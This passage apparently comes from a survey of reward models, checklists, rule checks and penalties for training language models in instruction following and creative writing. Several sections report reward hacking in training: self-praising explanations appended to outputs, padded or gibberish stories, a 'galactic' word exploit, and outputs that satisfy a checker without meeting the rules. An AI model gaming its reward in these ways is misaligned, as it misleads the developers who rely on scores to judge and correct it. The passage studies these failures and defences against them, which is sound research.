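| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 (original ratings) | 56.8 | 62.0 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback | ArmoRM | 58.6 | 60.8 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardAgent | 59.4 | 60.1 | 5.8 |

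CELLO is another test of complicated instructions, and MT-Bench gives marks out of 10 for general chat.

On the model's own responses, ArmoRM raised the IFEval score by 9.4 points, and RewardAgent, which adds rule checks to ArmoRM, raised it by 14.9. ArmoRM alone therefore achieved nearly two-thirds of the improvement, even though it doesn't count words. The checks added the other 5.5 points and didn't reduce chat quality.

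Adding the checks made almost no difference on the UltraFeedback responses. IFEval rose by 0.8 points, while CELLO and MT-Bench fell slightly. A likely reason is that these responses came from different language models. A stronger model tends to write better and follow instructions more often, so choosing well-written responses also selects many compliant ones. When one model writes all the responses, they differ less in quality, and finding the compliant one depends more on checking the rules.

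Training on UltraFeedback's responses selected by ArmoRM gave a score of 58.6 on IFEval, about the same as training on the model's own responses selected by RewardAgent. Better candidate responses could therefore help a small model as much as a verifier does, at least while the model still has a lot to learn from other models' responses.

### Checklists in place of a reward model

Viswanathan and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, although the training uses DPO. A checklist is a set of yes-or-no questions about a response, such as "Does the text contain 3 commas?" A response is acceptable only if every answer is yes. Unlike Peng and colleagues' rule verifier, a checklist can include soft constraints.

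They tried two ways of writing the checklists. In the direct method, they asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to turn the prompt into questions. In the other, four smaller Qwen models first answered the prompt, with varying success. The large model then read their answers, listed the ways a response could fail, and rated each question's importance from 0 to 100. In manual ratings of 50 prompts, 90% of these checklists kept each question to a single point, compared with 68% of the direct ones.

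Every checklist also includes one fixed item, with a weight of 100, for whether the response addresses the request directly and suits its context. Viswanathan and colleagues added it after models in early experiments learned to write an overview of a response instead of the response itself; an overview of a story, for example, can mention every required element without telling the story.

The method turns a prompt into a training pair as follows:

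1. The model in training writes two responses.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marks each response from 0 to 100 on every checklist item. It does this 25 times, and the method takes the average.
3. If a program can check the item exactly, the large model writes one. The program's result, 0 or 100, is averaged with the judge's mark.
4. The response's score is the average over all items, weighted by importance.
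5. The method keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item. The higher-scoring response in each becomes the preferred one.

Averaging the program's result with the judge's mark softens the penalty for a broken rule. Suppose the judge fails to notice that a list has nine words instead of five and gives both lists the same mark for length. All the marks below are invented:

| Checklist item | Weight | Five dull words | Nine vivid words |
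|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five words: judge | | 90 | 90 |
| Exactly five words: program | | 100 | 0 |
| Exactly five words: average | 100 | 95 | 45 |
| Words suit a story with this title | 75 | 60 | 95 |
| Direct and appropriate answer | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Weighted score | | 83.6 | 75.0 |

The five-word list scores higher. Without the program, both lists would keep the judge's 90, and the vivid nine-word list would win, 91.4 to 81.8. But unlike in RewardAgent, the program doesn't decide the ranking by itself. If the prompt had several more items on which the nine-word list did better, that list could win despite its length.

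### Results for a model that was already well tuned

Viswanathan and colleagues applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained extensively to follow instructions. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For comparison, they also trained the model on pairs chosen by ArmoRM, by a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, and by the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

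| Pairs chosen by | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 |

The IFEval columns give the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction. InFoBench divides open-ended requests into separate requirements and reports the share met. The FollowBench figure is the share of responses that met every constraint, averaged over five levels of difficulty. Arena-Hard measures general usefulness.

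Training on ArmoRM's choices lowered the strict IFEval score from 72.5 to 70.2 but raised InFoBench from 78.1 to 83.5, nearly as much as the checklists did. Many of InFoBench's requirements concern content, so a more thorough answer is likely to meet more of them, whereas thoroughness earns no points on IFEval.

The fall on IFEval is small, about 12 of the 541 prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their trained models varied moderately on this test, so slight differences are probably noise. ArmoRM's result alone would be weak evidence of harm, but it is more convincing because the strict score also fell with Skywork and with the judge that had no checklist.

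About half of ArmoRM's fall disappears under IFEval's more forgiving loose scoring, and Skywork's loose score rose. Some of the lost precision therefore seems to come from additions such as bold type or an introductory sentence. A reader would overlook these, but they would still cause problems for software that expects a bare list of five words.

The judge's size doesn't explain why the checklists worked, because the same judge did much worse without one. With the direct checklists, however, the strict IFEval score fell to 69.5, lower than with ArmoRM, while InFoBench rose to 84.3. The method avoided this drop in IFEval only when the large model had seen examples of how responses fail, and noise in IFEval could affect even this comparison.

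### Why ArmoRM helps one model and may cost another some precision

ArmoRM raised Zephyr's IFEval score by more than 9 points and seems to have lowered Qwen's by about 2. The most likely explanation is that the two models had different kinds of mistakes left to correct.

A pair teaches a model to follow a rule only if one response follows it and the other doesn't, and only if the reward model prefers the right one. Let d be the share of pairs that differ in this way, and a the reward model's accuracy on them. A wrong choice cancels a right one, so:

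net push towards the rule = d × (2a − 1)

Suppose half of a lightly tuned model's pairs differ in compliance, and ArmoRM ranks 70% of those correctly. The net push toward compliance is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.20. If 30% of a well-tuned model's pairs differ and ArmoRM ranks 55% of those correctly, the net push is 0.3 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.03.

ArmoRM is likely to be less accurate for the well-tuned model. A lightly tuned model often fails badly, by rambling or ignoring half the request, and such a response is usually worse in other ways too. A well-tuned model makes smaller mistakes, such as one comma too many in an otherwise excellent answer. ArmoRM's accuracy on Peng and colleagues' pairs was likewise lowest when the worse response broke only one constraint.

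The preference pairs also train the model on traits unrelated to the rule. If the preferred responses are usually more detailed, DPO makes the model's responses more detailed, which can put them over a word limit that the model used to meet. In a lightly tuned model, the net push toward following the rule is enough to make up for these failures, but in a well-tuned model it may not be.

Further training can damage a well-tuned model even without a reward model. When Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate answers from the 72-billion-parameter model, its strict IFEval score fell to 64.1. Part of the loss with ArmoRM could therefore be a general effect of retraining, which the better checklists offset.

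Human votes also suggest that training with ArmoRM helps less when the model is already good. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to choose DPO pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Chatbot Arena users then compared the resulting models. Training with ArmoRM raised the rating from 1178 to 1189, but the confidence intervals overlapped. On the usual scale for such ratings, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of comparisons. Training with four of the nine reward models, including both Skywork models, slightly lowered the rating.

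The two studies differ in other ways that could explain the contrast. Peng and colleagues chose the best and worst of eight responses, which gives larger differences in quality than choosing between two, as Viswanathan and colleagues did. Their prompts also came from UltraFeedback, the largest source of ArmoRM's ratings, so ArmoRM was scoring responses to the kind of prompts it was trained on. The direct test would be to train a lightly tuned and a well-tuned version of the same model on ArmoRM's choices for the same prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues came close by also training the untuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, but they trained it only with checklists and imitation, not on ArmoRM's choices.

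### A worse judge that trained a better model

The checklist score is less accurate than ArmoRM on most of RewardBench:

| Scored by | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 96.9% | 76.8% | 90.5% | 97.3% |
| Checklists | 90.0% | 80.7% | 71.4% | 88.5% |

A developer choosing from this table would pick ArmoRM and would probably end up with a model that follows instructions less well. Viswanathan and colleagues take this as further evidence that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to its value in training. That seems right for RewardBench, but the comparison is a little unfair to the checklists, which had no example responses here and were never meant to judge safety. They were more accurate than ArmoRM in difficult chat, where small differences matter most.

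The checklists also take a lot of compute. Marking the responses to 130,000 prompts took about four days on eight Nvidia H100 processors, while the DPO training took about three hours. Giving each item five marks instead of 25 cut the marking time from 92 hours to 40. IFEval and InFoBench results stayed about the same, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent. ArmoRM needs far less compute because it is roughly a tenth of the judge's size and reads each response once.

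RewardAgent uses an intermediate amount of compute. It needs several calls to a language model for each prompt, but a Python function that takes only the response as input can check all 32 candidates with almost no extra compute.

### When program checks did not help

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained models with part of the scoring removed. On FollowBench, where they separated the results by type of constraint, programs did worst exactly where they should have helped most:

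| Scoring method | Format | Style | Situation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 |
| ArmoRM | 62.0 | 89.3 | 71.8 | 58.4 |
| Checklists, programs only | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 |
| Checklists, judge only | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 55.2 |
| Checklists, both | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 |

The model met format constraints 68.7% of the time after training without programs and 64.0% of the time after training with them, even though programs are well suited to checking format. The programs seem to have helped instead with content, which they can hardly check. ArmoRM's results are also the opposite of what one might expect, with a small gain on format and its largest loss on constraints about a particular situation.

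Much of this may be chance. All the format figures are multiples of 1/150, so they probably come from 150 responses. If so, the gap between 68.7 and 64.0 is only seven responses. The gap on content is 14 responses out of about 125, which is less likely to be chance but hard to explain.

Results for the untuned Qwen2.5-7B are a second reason for doubt. After checklist training without programs, it met every constraint in 55.3% of FollowBench responses, compared with 51.7% with them. Its Arena-Hard score was also higher without programs, 23.1 compared with 19.4. However, the well-tuned model's average over all types of constraint was slightly higher with programs, 75.3 compared with 73.8.

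Faulty programs could be part of the reason. In one of the study's examples, the task is to translate a greeting into Spanish. The program gave full marks to a garbled response in several languages, while the judge gave it 0. Viswanathan and colleagues tell the language model to write a program only when it is certain the check will be exact, but they don't test the programs afterwards.

These results cast more doubt on automatically written checkers than on checking itself. Nobody can inspect every checker written for 130,000 different prompts. But a researcher who asks for five words under each of a thousand titles needs only one checker, and can test it on a few hundred lists before training starts.

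## Reinforcement learning for creative writing with quality and rule rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly writes responses and receives scores, often for hundreds of steps, so it can learn to produce whatever scores well, including features unrelated to good writing. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Training on ArmoRM or a similar score alone doesn't specifically teach a model to keep to a word limit, so several recent methods add rules, penalties or checks to the learned score.

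### What a model learns from a score alone

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B-Base on the score of a Bradley-Terry reward model. The trained model tended to append long explanations of how well its text met the user's requirements. They compared it with a model trained by their own method, Writing-Zero, and with an in-house model that had only imitated examples:

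| Model | Mean response length | Mean length of self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on a single score | 1,872 | 417 |
| Writing-Zero | 1,292 | 58 |
| Imitation only | 1,251 | 125 |

Jia and colleagues don't state the unit of length. They worked mostly in Chinese, so it could be characters or tokens. Either way, self-explanation made up 22% of the first model's output and about 4% of Writing-Zero's. Without the explanations, the first model's texts were still 18% longer.

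Some of that model's responses also degenerated into gibberish. It still scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, where a language model marks each response against criteria written for the prompt. Writing-Zero scored 8.29 and DeepSeek-R1 8.55. On Jia and colleagues' own test, which used a reward model trained on human annotations, Writing-Zero scored higher than the first model, 3.84 to 2.83. Most of the methods below also report gains on WritingBench, so those gains need some other evidence to support them.

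Stories in English can go wrong in a similar way. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the LitBench reward model's score. That score kept rising, but the model's score on a separate test, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

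### Comparing responses within a group

Writing-Zero changes both the reward model and the way its scores become rewards. Its generative reward model compares two responses to the same prompt by generating principles suited to that prompt, critiquing both responses and scoring each from 0 to 10. For every group of responses, the training method picks one at random as a temporary reference. A response that beats the reference gets +1 and any other gets −1. These values replace GRPO's usual advantage, which measures how far a response's score is above or below its group's average.

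If four stories rank A, B, C, D from best to worst and the reference is C, training makes A and B more probable and C and D less probable. The model learns little when the reference beats or loses to nearly every other response, so Jia and colleagues discard a group of 16 responses if 13 or more get the same verdict.

This limits how much the model can gain from an exploit. If self-praise adds five points to an ordinary reward model's score, the response gets a very large advantage. Under Writing-Zero, the response can only win or lose, and the margin doesn't affect its reward.

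The judge agreed with human preferences on only 57.5% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the single-score reward model. As with the checklists in the previous section, training with the less accurate judge produced the better model. But Jia and colleagues changed the judge and the training method together, so we can't tell from their results which change mattered.

The advantage was also much smaller when training started from the in-house model that already wrote well. On 166 prompts, human evaluators called 120 ties, preferring the new method's response 28 times and the single-score model's 18 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

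*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses a pairwise judge, but its references come from several language models and are sorted by quality. Once the model in training beats one reference, it is compared with a better one. This training raised a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's score from 83.7 to 87.2 on WritingBench and from 70.2 to 73.2 on a creative writing test. Neither method has a separate check for hard constraints.

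### RLMR's penalty for a failed check

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning with mixed rewards, which combines a writing reward model with a model that checks constraints.

The writing reward model was trained on 200,000 pairs of responses, in which people chose the better one for its quality, style, adherence to the prompt and the experience of reading it. Even though adherence was one of the criteria, the model can still score a response that breaks a rule above one that follows it. In one example, a user asks for an advertising slogan that starts with X and has at most 15 words. The model gives 9.0 to a 16-word slogan beginning "eXperience" and 8.9 to a 13-word slogan beginning "Xtreme".

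The checker is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which turns the prompt into a checklist and goes through it item by item. A response passes only if it meets every constraint. If it fails, it loses a penalty δ, which the method calculates afresh for each group:

δ = (n × highest failing score + n × γ − sum of all scores) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of responses in the group and k is the number that failed. The margin γ, usually 0.5, sets how far the best failing response should fall below the group's average. Any failing response then has a negative advantage and becomes less probable.

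Liao and colleagues illustrate this with three responses and a γ of 1. The original scores add up to 19, so δ = (3 × 8 + 3 × 1 − 19) / (3 − 1) = 4.

| Response | Check | Original score | Advantage without penalty | Adjusted score | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes | 8 | +0.71 | 8 | +1.39 |
| B | Fails | 8 | +0.71 | 4 | −0.46 |
| C | Passes | 3 | −1.41 | 3 | −0.93 |

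The penalty makes only A more probable, whereas training without it would favour A and B equally. B still scores higher than C, so the method doesn't always rank compliance above quality, and training can still make a compliant but badly written response less probable.

The formula doesn't work if every response fails, because n − k is then zero. Liao and colleagues discard those groups, along with groups in which all the scores are very high or very low. The formula can also give a negative number if the failing responses already score far below the average. Liao and colleagues require a positive penalty but don't specify its value in that case.

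### Why a fixed bonus is not enough

The obvious alternative, rescaling the writing score and the check to run from 0 to 1 and averaging them, can still reinforce responses that break a rule. A failed check lowers the combined score by 0.5 and quality can add at most 0.5, so a compliant response always scores at least as high as one that breaks a rule. But GRPO makes a response more probable if it scores above its group's average. If one response passes and three fail, their scores might be 0.75, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10. The average is 0.35, so the failing response that scored 0.40 also becomes more probable.

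Setting failing scores to zero, as Lanchantin and colleagues did in evaluation, would prevent this as long as the other scores are positive. If at least one response complied, the average would be above zero, and every failing response would score below it. RLMR's penalty has the same effect but preserves quality differences among the failing responses.

With ArmoRM, though, the margin would have to be much smaller than 0.5. The table shows the advantages of four word lists with plausible but invented ArmoRM scores, when the prompt asks for five words:

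| List | ArmoRM score | Failures set to zero | RLMR, γ = 0.5 | RLMR, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five dull words | 0.14 | +0.86 | +0.98 | +0.45 |
| Five better words | 0.16 | +1.13 | +1.02 | +1.34 |
| Nine vivid words | 0.17 | −1.00 | −0.98 | −0.45 |
| Seven ordinary words | 0.15 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −1.34 |

When γ is 0.5, the two compliant lists get almost the same advantage, so the model learns little beyond producing the right number of words. At 0.01, it still learns to avoid the wrong number of words, but it is also clearly rewarded for choosing better words.

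### What RLMR achieved

Liao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with each kind of reward:

| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Rule check only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

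WriteEval is the paper's own set of 890 writing tasks. The WriteEval score is how often Claude Opus 4 preferred the model's response to the best of six other models' responses. ComplexBench tests instructions that combine several constraints.

When trained on the writing score alone, the model wrote responses that grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average and obeyed fewer rules. When trained on the rule check alone, it followed complex instructions much better but wrote worse. RLMR beat the plain average on all four tests and also scored higher on writing than the model trained only on writing quality. Keeping responses from growing longer may have improved both the writing and the compliance.

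RLMR also beat the plain average on all but one test with three other models. On ComplexBench with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RLMR scored 52.35% and the plain average scored 53.91%.

Human evaluators compared overall quality on 200 prompts. RLMR won outright in 45.5% of comparisons with the writing-only model and 33.5% of comparisons with the plain average. The abstract reports a win rate of 72.75%, which probably combines the two comparisons and counts ties, because a win rate from a single comparison on 200 prompts would be a multiple of 0.5%.

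### UniCreative's penalties for length and planning

The three-part reward in *UniCreative* includes a pairwise comparison and a format penalty. A generative judge compares each response with another from its group, and the response gets +2 for a win and −2 for a loss. A response loses 5 points if it contains an outline when the task calls for a short text, or lacks one when the task calls for a long text. The judge doesn't see the outline.

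The third part penalises length. A long text loses points for every token below a minimum, and a short one for every token above a maximum, up to 5 points in either case:

long text: −min(λ × max(0, minimum − length), 5)

short text: −min(λ × max(0, length − maximum), 5)

Here λ is the penalty per token. A response that wins its comparison outscores a losing response of acceptable length as long as the winner's penalty is below 4, since 2 − 4 = −2. Quality therefore outweighs small misses in length but not large ones.

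Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way raised its WritingBench score from 77.1 to 82.4, and its score on the length-specific criteria from 76.9 to 80.6. On short Chinese greetings, its share of excellent ratings rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. The comparison is with the same model before training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the length penalties.

These penalties suit broad categories of task, such as greetings and novels, but not prompts that ask for an exact word count. The minimum and maximum depend only on whether the task is long or short, so a limit loose enough for a poem would not distinguish five words from nine.

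### Teaching the reward model what a missing requirement looks like

A different approach is to train the reward model to detect broken rules. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) start with a response to a writing instruction that has several requirements. They then remove one or more requirements and obtain another response to the shortened instruction. They give the reward model the full instruction with both responses and train it with the Bradley-Terry loss to score the original response higher.

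For instance, a model asked for five sad words about the sea might answer with exactly five, but if it is asked only for sad words about the sea, it will probably write some other number. Few pairs in ordinary preference data depend on a rule like this, but here nearly every pair does, and nobody has to label them by hand. Some labels will still be wrong, because a response written without the requirement can meet it by accident.

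Ren and colleagues tested reward models on 550 sets of five responses. DeepSeek-R1 wrote one response to the full instruction and four to versions with one, two, three and four requirements removed. A reward model had to rank them in that order. The correlation below uses the same formula as Kendall's tau:

| Reward model or judge | Correlation | All five in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues' model, 7 billion | 0.946 | 78.0% |
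| Qwen2.5-72B as a judge | 0.936 | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | 0.854 | 60.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 0.754 | 32.9% |
| People | 0.957 | 79.4% |

The small reward model nearly matched people, but this test is much easier than some others. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 0.754 on it and 0.133 on Wen and colleagues' more closely matched responses. A response to an instruction missing four of its five requirements is usually easy to recognise, so the high scores don't guarantee that the new reward model would detect one extra word.

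In GRPO training, the new reward model improved writing scores more than Skywork's did. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's WritingBench score from 57.0 to 64.4 and its score on the length criteria from 55.6 to 67.3. Training with the Skywork model raised the WritingBench score to 61.2. On Arena-Write, which compares responses with those of six strong models, Qwen's score rose from 21.5 to 26.1 with the new reward model and to 23.5 with Skywork's. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, the method improved the WritingBench score by only 1.5 points.

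### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues don't try to list the faults in advance. Their method, Dynalize, looks for new exploits while the model trains:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their reward scores. It looks for faults in the responses that scored above their group's average.
2. It may describe one new fault as a penalty, provided that no existing penalty already covers it.
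3. A smaller language model checks every new response against the current penalties. Each fault it finds costs the response 0.5 points.
4. The system drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses shows the fault any more.

The reward is therefore:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of faults found

The creative-writing run produced 15 penalties, at least five of them for padding. These include penalties for stories that run well past 2,000 words with extra scenes, sentimental epilogues after the story has ended, and chains of revelations that add words without advancing the plot. Fein and colleagues had balanced the LitBench training pairs for length, but the model evidently still earned high scores with padded stories. Other penalties cover garbled text, villains who convert after one short speech, and cosmic stakes in a story about a sheep.

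| Training reward | Best EQ-Bench score | Final EQ-Bench score | Reward model's score, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Dynalize scored 1.26 points lower on the reward model but 5.7 points higher on the separate test. However, the same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties and marked the EQ-Bench stories. Two other judges confirmed the improvement in a parallel experiment on counselling conversations, but Baldo and colleagues report no such check for stories.

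They also tried to repair the reward model, though only for counselling. To its original 30,000 pairs they added about 15,000 that showed the discovered faults, then started again. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% and 78.5%), and the model in training hacked it too, mostly in new ways. This is a good reason to keep looking for exploits during training rather than expect one correction to last.

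Dynalize penalises stories that repeat a line from the prompt as a refrain, though some good stories do this deliberately. It also penalises only faults that the large model detects across several responses, so a researcher who needs exactly five words should still count the words.

### All-or-nothing checks or partial credit

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes two common ways to reward a response when a prompt has several constraints. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the response meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. The constraint satisfaction rate allows partial credit because it is the share of constraints the response meets. The two are identical when there is only one constraint.

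Liao and colleagues defend all-or-nothing checks by arguing that, in creative writing, meeting only some of the constraints is functionally the same as failing completely. They also want to stop the model from breaking one rule to satisfy another. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training language models, also uses an all-or-nothing reward, for 14,000 prompts with two to six constraints each.

The main objection is that a model may almost never earn the reward. If a prompt has five rules and each response has an independent 50% chance of meeting each, only 1 response in 32 meets them all. The chance that a group of 16 contains none is:

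(31/32)¹⁶ = 0.60

In 60% of groups, every response would get 0, so the model would learn nothing from them. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) addresses this by adding constraints one at a time. Without this gradual build-up, rewards were sparser and the model followed constraints less well.

Partial credit also avoids the problem. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) uses the constraint satisfaction rate on 3,000 prompts, some of them for creative writing. *Rubrics to Tokens* criticizes this kind of reward as ambiguous. If the rules are "five words", "no other text" and "include *tide*", a nine-word list and a five-word list with a chatty introduction may both get two-thirds, so the reward doesn't distinguish the two mistakes.

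*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. The model could learn both constraints faster with the all-or-nothing reward. But when it initially met one constraint far more often than the other, partial credit could succeed where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

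Partial credit can slow learning. For example, if two of four responses meet one of two constraints and the others meet neither, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. GRPO then makes the half-correct responses more probable, even if the way they meet one constraint makes the other harder to meet. An all-or-nothing reward does not change the model until a response meets both.

The better reward for training depends on how often the model already follows every rule. An all-or-nothing reward is simple and gives a clear target if most groups contain a fully compliant response. When few groups do, partial credit or a gradual build-up is probably necessary.

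Liao and colleagues' broader claim that partial compliance is worthless in creative writing is less convincing, because one of their own examples contradicts it. In it, a doctor wants a reply to a patient's thank-you letter, with fixed opening and closing sentences. A warm reply without the required opening gets 3 points, while a stiff reply with both sentences gets 2. These scores are sensible, because the doctor can paste in the missing sentence in seconds but would have to rewrite the stiff reply.

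### When the checker is wrong

A mistaken check is especially harmful in RLMR because the result determines the sign of the advantage. In the three-response example, if the checker had mixed up the two responses that scored 8, training would have made the one that broke the rule more likely and the one that followed it less likely.

Such mistakes are likely because the checker is a language model, even for rules that a program could check. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B had a tau of only 0.181 when it checked constraints one at a time. Liao and colleagues' results may show this problem. Training only on the checker's verdicts raised the score on ComplexBench, which uses questions about each requirement, by 9 points, but slightly lowered the score on IFEval, where programs check the rules. The model may have learned to satisfy the checker more than the rules themselves.

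Models' explanations of their own work could make this worse. Jia and colleagues found that models add claims about how well they met the requirements even when they hadn't met them. Such claims might influence a language model used as a checker, though not a program that counts words.

The handling of technical failures can also create a loophole. *Writer-R1* (2026) trains writing models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge marks separately. If the judge's output contains no valid scores, the response gets a default reward of 0.4. A response that would have scored 0.2 therefore earns more if it causes the judge's output to be invalid. There is no evidence that a model has exploited this, but discarding the response would be safer than giving it a default reward.

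### Rules met in letter only

Even a perfect rule checker can pass a bad answer. For example, "the, the, the, the, the" satisfies a rule requiring exactly five words, and "Xtreme", a misspelling of "extreme", satisfies a rule requiring a word that starts with X.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses programs to check whether responses follow the constraints, and three recent language models to judge how well they answer the request. The models gave lower scores when the prompts included constraints. According to the paper, training on the program checks alone can reinforce this failure to answer the request well.

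It explains the problem with Bayes' rule. For a request, a constraint and a response:

P(response given request and constraint) ∝ P(response given request) × P(constraint met given response)

The program supplies only the last factor and leaves out how likely the response would be as an answer to the request alone. *The, the, the, the, the* would be a very unlikely answer to a request for story words. The study's remedy, CALIF, adjusts the program's reward according to whether the response's likelihood falls within a range suited to the prompt.

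Rewarding likelihood needs care in creative work, where the most likely answer is often the dullest. Lanchantin and colleagues trained their models to prefer rare responses. Rewarding a range of likelihoods instead of the highest should help, but the range would have to be wide enough to include *lighthouse* and *cataract* as well as *eyes* and *world*.

Rubrics can cover faults that no program detects. Rajendhran and colleagues used a judge's rubric as the reward in GRPO and included predictable plots and clichés among its criteria. But a model can also exploit a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as overfitting to brittle rubrics, in which the model learns the criteria's wording instead of the quality they are meant to measure.

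Pyatkin and colleagues have a simpler remedy for models that neglect the main task. They use a general reward model's score only for responses whose reward from the rule check is above zero. For the word lists, this would be much like applying Lanchantin and colleagues' zeroing during training. A program would reject lists of the wrong length, and ArmoRM would rank the rest. The model could no longer gain reward from extra words, but it could still learn which five words ArmoRM scores too highly. A researcher would need to read samples throughout training to catch words like "galactic".
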